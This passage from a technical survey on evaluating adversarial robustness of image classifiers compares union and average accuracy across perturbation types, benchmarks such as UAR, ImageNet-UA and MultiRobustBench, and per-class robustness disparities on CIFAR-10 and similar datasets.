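| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Union accuracy | 60% | 0% |

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. The CIFAR-10 model ranked first under L∞ averages 45.7% over L1, L2 and L∞, slightly more than the 45.1% of the model trained on all three. But its union accuracy is at most 7.8%, compared with at most 36.0% for the other model.

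The result also depends on the sizes of the balls. *S2O* (2026), which describes a training method based on weight statistics, reports union accuracy for two sets of sizes. The first set has bounds of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 2/255 for L∞. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of only 0.43, so the L∞ ball lies inside the L2 ball and adds nothing to the union. In the second set, with bounds of 1.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, each ball contains perturbations that the others exclude.

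Even the union does not cover an attacker who mixes perturbations, for example by using half the L∞ budget and half the permitted rotation on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers, mixing two norm-bounded perturbations is no more effective than choosing the better one for each image. Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts can be more effective, and they found the same pattern in their neural networks.

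### Perturbations that norms measure poorly

A slight shift or a change of tint can have a very large norm, so attacks of this kind need their own measures of strength. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use these for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | What it does | How the tester sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv | Moves each pixel by a small amount | ε up to 0.1; the penalty on uneven movement has weight 0.0025/ε, so it weakens as ε grows |
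| ReColor | Maps each colour to another | ε up to 0.1; the penalty on treating neighbouring pixels differently has weight 0.0036/ε |
| Elastic | Warps the image along a smoothed field of displacements | Largest displacement before smoothing, less than one pixel |
| JPEG | Changes the frequency values that a JPEG file stores | L1 bound up to 20, or L∞ bound up to 0.2, on those values |
| LPIPS | Changes the image in any way | Limit of up to 0.5 on the LPIPS distance |

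The ranking excludes global changes such as rotation, hue and brightness because these are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which can change each pixel differently.

Many such attacks run ordinary PGD on hidden variables δ instead of on pixels. A differentiable function A turns the image x and these variables into the altered image A(x, δ). In a snow attack, for instance, δ controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. The tester limits ‖δ‖_p, so the projection step is as simple as in pixel-based PGD, even when the change to the image is complicated.

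### Comparable strengths: UAR and ImageNet-UA

The numbers that set these strengths have no common scale. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used strengths of up to 16 for elastic distortion, 2 for JPEG and 8,192 for artificial fog. To put attacks on a common scale, they measured each attack's strength by how accurate a model can be after training against it. For attack A at size ε, the adversarial training accuracy ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves with a fixed architecture.

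To choose six sizes for each attack, they first found a range. The smallest size is the largest one that barely hurts an adversarially trained model. The largest is the first that pushes such a model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Within this range they doubled the size repeatedly, then kept the six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of the L∞ attack. The score for one attack, its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, is

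UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

where Acc is the accuracy of the model under test. A score of 50 means that the model keeps half as much accuracy, summed over the six sizes, as models trained for that attack.

UAR divides the sum of a model's accuracies by the sum of the ATA values, so the small sizes, where accuracies are usually highest, count most. For L∞, the six ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9. A model that matched the first five and had zero accuracy at the largest size would still have a UAR of 96.4.

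mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes). Kang and colleagues intended defenders not to train on these. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, raising the maximum size of the L∞ perturbations used in training from 4/255 to 16/255 increased UAR for L∞ from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing on L∞ alone would have shown only the improvement. Training against L2 gave the best mUAR of any single norm, 50.7. Training against both L2 and L∞ took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

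In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to 19 attacks outside the norms, 18 of them new. The work appeared in 2024 as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. Eight core attacks, each at three strengths, determine the new score, UA2. It drops the division by ATA and simply averages accuracy over the eight attacks, usually at medium strength. Four of their results show how much the average can conceal:

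| Model | L∞, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest accuracy on a core attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, pre-trained without labels | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against L∞ | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |

ConvNeXt-V2-large beats the L2-trained ResNet-50 on UA2 by more than five points, even though it misclassifies every image under the JPEG attack. The L2-trained model reaches 39.7% accuracy under JPEG but fails against the kaleidoscope attack, which lays coloured polygons over the picture.

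### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack: L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColor, elastic, two forms of JPEG and LPIPS. They ran each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. For the three norms, they saved time by running only two of AutoAttack's four component attacks, targeted Auto-PGD and targeted FAB. None of the defences had been trained on every attack in the set.

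Their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy under each attack by a reference accuracy. If K is the set of attacks, acc(h, P) the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) the best accuracy that any model could achieve, then

CR_avg(h) = 100 × average over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

CR_worst(h) = 100 × minimum over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

Nobody knows acc*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three small networks (ResNet-18) directly against P and averaging their accuracies. A model gets a ratio of 50 if its accuracy is 30% on an attack with a reference accuracy of 60%, or 10% on a harder attack with a reference accuracy of 20%. Unlike UAR, the ratio adjusts for difficulty separately at each attack strength. The set K also includes the case of no attack.

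The highest average ratio was 67.76, for a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations with extra data. A network trained only against L2, with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since no reference accuracy can exceed 100%, every defence had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under some attack, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

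Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best ratio for any defence, averaged over the 20 strengths, was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv. In further experiments, more synthetic data raised the average ratio but often did not improve the worst case. Smaller networks generally had higher ratios than larger ones, contrary to the usual pattern in single-norm tests.

The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, asks whether accuracy drops suddenly between attacks of similar difficulty. The strength s(P) of an attack is the reference networks' error under it. The constant is the largest value of

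|acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

over pairs in which the defence trained against P₁, or a weaker version of it, and the two strengths differ by at most 3 percentage points. If the reference errors are 40.0% and 40.5% and the model's accuracies are 50% and 20%, the ratio is 30/0.5 = 60. Lower is better.

The constant is hard to interpret in practice. One defence has a value of 5,823. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the two attack strengths behind that value differ by less than 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. A difference that small is almost certainly noise, because each reference comes from three training runs. The constant also can't be used to compare defences trained on different attacks. A defence trained without adversarial examples scored 1.75, but its only P₁ is the unaltered image, so few pairs enter the calculation.

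### Developments since 2023

Later methods have raised union accuracy for small sets of attacks. *RAMP* (2024) reports union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet for models fine-tuned to resist L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. *S2O* reports the best union accuracy so far for both sets of perturbation sizes it tests. Certified union accuracy is far lower. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), it is 16.8% for one CIFAR-10 model, with an L1 bound no larger than 1.

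Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume that defenders learn of attacks one at a time and fine-tune the model after each. Fine-tuning on a new attack tends to reduce robustness to the old ones. The researchers proved that, apart from a sampling term, the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move the logits. They therefore penalized that movement during training, which raised union accuracy over L2, StAdv and ReColor by 5.48 points. The model had already trained on all three attacks when this accuracy was measured, so the gain mostly concerns known attacks.

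Some evidence also suggests that robustness transfers to attacks outside the training set. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), two methods of training on several norms gave almost twice the union accuracy of the best other models against unseen attacks outside those norms. But *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that researchers still have little idea which other attacks a given defence will resist. Testing has also become broader. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) runs all four members of AutoAttack under each of three norms and adds common image corruptions. None of these figures comes from MultiRobustBench's 180 attacks, so they do not overturn its worst-case result.

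### Worst case or average

Tramèr and Boneh prefer union accuracy for security, since an attacker will use whatever works on each image. Maini and colleagues add that it gives every method the same objective, whereas with separate accuracies readers must decide how large a gain in L1 robustness would justify a loss in L∞ robustness.

Dai and colleagues object that one very hard attack can decide the score. If no model can do better than guess under some attack, every model's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 will be about 10% or less, however different the models are otherwise. Dividing by the reference accuracy was meant to correct this, but does so only partly. When they trained a network for longer against LPIPS perturbations, its worst-case ratio rose for every attack type except elastic, but its overall score fell. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image is right 10% of the time under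 any attack, so its worst-case ratio is at least 10, three times that of the best real defence.

The average can hide a complete failure on one type of attack, as it does for the ConvNeXt with 0% under JPEG attacks. It also depends on how many similar attacks the suite contains, whereas duplicating an attack does not change the worst case. MultiRobustBench includes two forms of JPEG attack, which gives JPEG robustness twice the weight of colour robustness in the average ratio.

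The union is the better measure for a security claim, provided that the attack strengths are reasonable. Kang and colleagues' upper limit on perturbation size is a sensible starting point, because beyond roughly that size even a model trained against the attack fails or people can no longer recognise the picture. A tester should also name the attack that produced the lowest score, so that readers can judge whether a real attacker could use it.

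## Reporting results for each class

Robust accuracy can also differ widely between the classes of a single model. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with PGD. Under attack, the model classified 71.9% of ships correctly but only 21.2% of cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so cats are not underrepresented.

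### Four measures

Let a_c be the share of test images of class c that the model classifies correctly after the attack. If several attacks run, a_c uses the worst case for each image. For C classes with an average accuracy of ā, the usual summaries are:

- worst-class accuracy, min_c a_c;
- the gap between the best and worst class, max_c a_c − min_c a_c;
- the variance across classes, (1/C) · Σ_c (a_c − ā)²;
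- the normalised standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance divided by ā.

When all classes have the same number of test images, ā is the overall robust accuracy.

Reports of the gap or the variance should also give the average and worst-class accuracy, because the gap can shrink without any class improving. If three classes have accuracies of 70%, 50% and 30%, reducing the first two to 40% and 35% shrinks the gap from 40 points to 10. A model that always fails has no gap at all. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists such a case, an ordinarily trained network with 0% accuracy in every class under PGD.

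All four measures also depend on ε. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) avoids this by comparing the full distribution of each group's distances from the decision boundary. The groups can be classes, or groups of people within a class. In its example, a model estimates age from faces, and a perturbation of a given size fools it on a Black woman's face but not on a white man's.

### Results by attack and class

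Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, ran five attacks on each of four CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The transferred examples come from an ordinarily trained network, and the query attack is NAttack, a black-box method.

| Class | Transfer | FGSM | Margin loss | Queries | PGD |
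|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 84.5 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 63.8 |
| Automobile | 87.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 71.6 |
| Bird | 71.0 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 39.1 |
| Cat | 68.3 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 25.3 |
| Deer | 78.9 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Dog | 69.2 | 49.4 | 41.0 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| Frog | 86.3 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 57.4 |
| Horse | 82.9 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Ship | 87.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 64.4 | 63.1 |
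| Truck | 86.4 | 78.5 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 65.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| Gap | 19.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Variance | 56.1 | 191.9 | 212.5 | 190.5 | 224.3 |

Cat is the weakest class and automobile the strongest under every attack, and the same is true of the other three models.

Moving from FGSM to PGD lowers overall accuracy from 65.5% to 52.1%. Automobile falls from 81.2% to 71.6%, losing 12% of its accuracy, while cat falls from 41.5% to 25.3%, losing 39%. Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are more effective mainly against the vulnerable classes. This is clearly true of relative losses, since the four classes with below-average accuracy (bird, cat, deer and dog) lose 29% of the accuracy they had under FGSM, while the other six lose 17%.

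The pattern is weaker in percentage points. The four weak classes lose 14.3 points on average and the others 12.7, and frog and ship both lose more than dog. But the weak classes lose more on average in all four models, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Tian and colleagues suggest that many images of these classes lie close to the decision boundary. Whatever the cause, a weak attack overstates accuracy most for the worst class. This model's accuracy is about a quarter higher under FGSM than under PGD overall, but almost two thirds higher for cats.

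A sharper example is hypersphere embedding, a defence that produces unusually even class probabilities, which weaken an attack on cross-entropy. When Tian and colleagues multiplied its logits by 50 before running PGD, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% on cats, but only from 79.3% to 71.8% on automobiles. Deer and cats account for about 40% of the total drop.

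The table can also show a failure that isn't visible in the overall figures. PGD is the strongest attack overall, but it leaves 57.4% of frog images correctly classified, while the query attack leaves only 53.7%. PGD must therefore have missed some frog images that the query attack broke, and an ensemble of the two attacks would reduce accuracy on the frog class to 53.7% or lower.

### Where the errors go

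A confusion matrix under attack has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The diagonal holds the correct predictions, and the other entries show which wrong classes the attack reached. (Some papers swap rows and columns.) Tian and colleagues give the full cat row for a model trained with TRADES, under 20 steps of PGD with rescaled logits. Of 1,000 cats, the model predicted:

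| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Deer | Bird | Horse | Any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 710 | 88 | 64 | 38 | 43 | 15 | 42 |
| Attacked | 262 | 254 | 139 | 113 | 82 | 53 | 97 |

After the attack, the model labels almost as many cats "dog" as "cat". Other animals account for 87% of the errors, compared with 86% before the attack, so the attack mostly made the model's existing confusions more frequent.

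The row also separates two reasons for a low score. The model misclassified 290 cat images without any attack, and the attack caused it to misclassify 448 of the remaining 710. If a class table omits accuracy on unaltered images, readers can't tell how many errors the attack caused.

An untargeted attack tends to reach whichever wrong class is easiest, so the confusion matrix understates what an attacker could achieve. A cat image in the "dog" column might also have been changed so that the model classified it as a frog. Measuring how many cat images can be misclassified as trucks requires an attack that targets the truck class. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) treats two imbalances as separate problems: some classes are easier to attack, and some wrong classes receive more of the adversarial examples.

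### GF-Score

In April 2026, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared the classes of 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench without attacking them. Their method computes a score for each image from the model's outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

s(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_y − max_{i≠y} pᵢ, 0 )

If the correct class has 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2, the score is 1.253 × 0.6 = 0.75. A misclassified image scores 0. A class's score is the average over its images, and each image takes only one forward pass.

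Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 models, and dog in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness.

Low-scoring models may have smaller gaps between classes because scores cannot go below zero, which leaves them little room for a gap. The model with the smallest gap, 0.11, has an average score of 0.105, and its best class scores 0.158. The model with the largest gap, 0.43, has an average of 0.488, and its worst class scores 0.218, more than the best class of the first model does. Relative to the average score, inequality between classes is lower in the second model, with a Gini coefficient of 0.142 compared with 0.194 in the first.

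The two models also have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 72.91% for the high-scoring one and 73.66% for the other. Most of the difference in score therefore seems to come from confidence rather than robustness.

Attack results do not show the gap between average and worst-class accuracy growing with robustness either. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) list a small L2-trained network with an average of 68.0% and a worst class of 42.6% under AutoAttack, a gap of 25 points. A much stronger network has 84.9% and 67.0%, a gap of 18 points. Under L∞, the gap is 27 to 30 points in four models whose averages range from 52.5% to 63.3%.

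Shah and colleagues call their scores certified, meaning that s(x) is supposed to be a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the prediction. They take this guarantee from *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which applies the same formula to images from a generative model that turns Gaussian noise z into an image G(z). The proof relies on a lemma that shifting Gaussian noise by a distance t changes a function's average over that noise by at most √(2/π) · t.

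The lemma covers a shift of the noise, G(z + t), but an attacker changes the pixels, G(z) + δ. The proof does not limit how fast the model's outputs change with the pixels. The lemma also concerns an average over images, so it cannot certify any single image.

Rescaling the logits shows that the guarantee fails. Multiplying them by a large number before the softmax pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any prediction, so nearly every correctly classified image scores close to 1.25, however near it is to the decision boundary. The same change raises the scores of an undefended network, and Maho and colleagues found that perturbations of about 0.15 halve the accuracy of one such network on ImageNet. Li and colleagues themselves raised one model's score from 0.507 to 1.216 by changing only how it turns logits into outputs.

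The GF-Score paper checked 20 images and found that each score was below the distance a Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed. This is encouraging for one model at one setting, but it is not a certificate. GF-Score is better understood as a table of average confidence margins. Its result for cats is believable mainly because actual attacks are consistent with it.

### Why some classes are weaker

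Similarity between classes is the best-supported explanation for the disparity. Zhi and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network represents cats much as it does dogs, birds and deer, and that attacked images tend to be mistaken for a similar class. This is only a correlation, but Tian and colleagues tested the idea by removing all dogs from the training set and retraining the model. Of 200 attacked cat images that the first model had classified as dogs, the retrained model classified 119 as cats, although it could have mistaken them for frogs or deer. *DAFA* (2024) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that similarity between classes makes the disparity worse.

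Automobiles resemble trucks, yet both are among the strongest classes, so resembling one other class is evidently not enough to make a class weak. Cats, by contrast, can be confused with five other animals.

The background of an image also affects robustness. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds, so they gave all 1,000 cat images in the test set white backgrounds. The number classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403, while the number classified correctly without an attack rose only from 710 to 742. When they gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, the classifier confused attacked digits with others that had the same background colour.

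The role of adversarial training is more disputed. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) argues that it sacrifices performance on the difficult classes and that ordinary training causes no similar problem. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) finds differences between classes in ordinary models too, and says that adversarial training makes them worse.

In results from Zhao and colleagues for one architecture, adversarial training raised the average error rate and the worst class's error rate on unaltered images by similar factors. The average error rate was 5.4% after ordinary training and 16.0% after adversarial training, an increase by a factor of 3.0. The worst class's error rate was 13.7% and 36.1%, an increase by a factor of 2.6. The worst class lost more accuracy (22 points, from 86.3% to 63.9%) than the average did (11 points, from 94.6% to 84.0%) because its error rate was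 already higher.

It therefore seems to enlarge differences that the data already contain. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) supports this view, since it found marked class differences in ordinarily trained models when measuring robustness to typical rather than worst-case perturbations. The training method still matters, because some methods greatly improve results for the weakest class.

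### Training for the worst class

Three papers from 2025 take different routes to this goal. CODAT, by Zhi and colleagues, minimises the average loss over classes plus a multiple of its standard deviation across classes:

average_c(L_c) + √( η · variance_c(L_c) )

where L_c is the loss on attacked images of class c, and η sets how much the spread counts. ABSLD, by Zhao and colleagues, trains a small network to imitate a larger one's probabilities, and makes those probabilities sharper for the classes on which the small network does worst. Jin and colleagues add a penalty on the largest singular value of the confusion matrix under attack, since this value, times a constant, is an upper limit on the worst class's error rate.

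The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack with the L∞ norm, before and after each change in training. The results for Jin and colleagues are from the setting with the higher worst-class accuracy.

| Method | Starting point | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAT | PGD training, ResNet-18 | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% |
| ABSLD | RSLAD, an earlier imitation method, ResNet-18 | 51.3% → 50.3% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
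| Jin and colleagues | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | TRADES with perturbed weights, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.2% → 54.5% | 25.8% → 37.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | Training with a million synthetic images, WideResNet-70-16 | 63.3% → 62.7% | 35.1% → 39.3% |

The worst class gains 4 to 14 points, while the average usually falls by 0.5 to 2 points. The average understates the losses in the other classes because the worst class's gain offsets part of them. With CODAT, the weakest class gained at least 13.5 points but the total across all ten classes fell by 4.4, so the other nine must have lost about 18 points, an average of two each. CODAT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.8% to 80.6%.

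The average rose in only one case, and the two extra epochs of training that Jin and colleagues gave the model may partly explain that rise. Their gains are also much smaller on the strongest network, which suggests that part of the improvement on the other networks came from fixing a poor starting point.

Worst-class accuracy varies a lot between laboratories. Three groups each trained an 18-layer network with ordinary PGD training. Their average accuracies under AutoAttack were 47.0%, 46.4% and 47.4%, but their worst-class accuracies were 18.8%, 16.8% and 12.9%. A lead of a point or two over a rival method, such as CODAT's 32.3% against 30.9% for the earlier method WAT, is therefore weak evidence if it comes from a single run. Zhao and colleagues also note that worst-class accuracy fluctuates during training, so they keep the version of the network with the best combination of average and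 worst-class accuracy. Using the test images to choose that version would favour lucky results.

### Sampling error within a class

A class result rests on far fewer images than the overall figure. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is now the number of images in the class:

| Test set | Images per class | Standard error at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
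| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| ImageNet, all validation images | 50 | 6.1 points |

The gains on CIFAR-10 in the table of training methods are large compared with 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, however, CODAT raises the worst class by only one image, from 1% to 2%. Zhi and colleagues summarise such results with a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which compares the relative gain of the worst class with the relative loss of the average. The coefficient is higher for this one-image gain (2.81) than for the gain of 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 (2.03), because going from 1% to 2% is a doubling. Similarly, Jin and colleagues raise the worst class of Tiny-ImageNet from 0% to 4%, which is two of its 50 test images.

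Testers sometimes use fewer images than the dataset offers. Nine of the ten class results in the margin-loss column of the attack table are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests that Tian and colleagues ran that attack on 200 images per class. The standard error for cat would then be 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the cat and dog results.

A test on 1,000 ImageNet images has one image per class on average. A class with a single image scores either 0% or 100%, and if the images are drawn at random, more than a third of the classes have none. Such a test can estimate overall accuracy to within a few points but cannot identify a weak class. Even the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses give only about five per class.

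The lowest measured class accuracy tends to be below the true minimum, because some classes do badly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 25% in each of 100 classes and each is tested on 100 images, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 15%. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, it will be about 7%. The highest measured accuracy tends to be too high for the same reason, so the gap between the best and worst classes is overstated. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, the minimum is only about two points too low, so worst-class results on CIFAR-10 are much more trustworthy. GF-Score's finding that two of five ImageNet models have a class with a score of 0.000 also needs correcting for this bias, because it is a minimum over 1,000 classes of 50 images each.

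Shah and colleagues give an error bound for CIFAR-10: with 95% probability, all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values. Two classes must therefore differ by more than 0.137 for the bound to show that their true scores differ, and the two lowest classes don't differ that much in any of the 17 models. The bound is very cautious, so the true errors are probably far smaller. But all 17 models appear to have been scored on the same cat images, so an unusually hard sample would lower the result for cats in every model.

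Pooling classes reduces the noise. Zhao and colleagues report the average accuracy of the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100, which uses 1,000 images instead of the 100 in a single class. ABSLD raises this average under AutoAttack from 3.7% to 5.6% on one network, while the average over all classes falls from 26.5% to 25.4%. Choosing the ten worst classes after seeing the results still biases the figure downwards. A tester can avoid this by using half of the images to choose the classes and the other half to measure them, or by fixing the groups in advance. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories of five classes each, and with 500 images per category, the standard error at 25% accuracy falls to 1.9 points.
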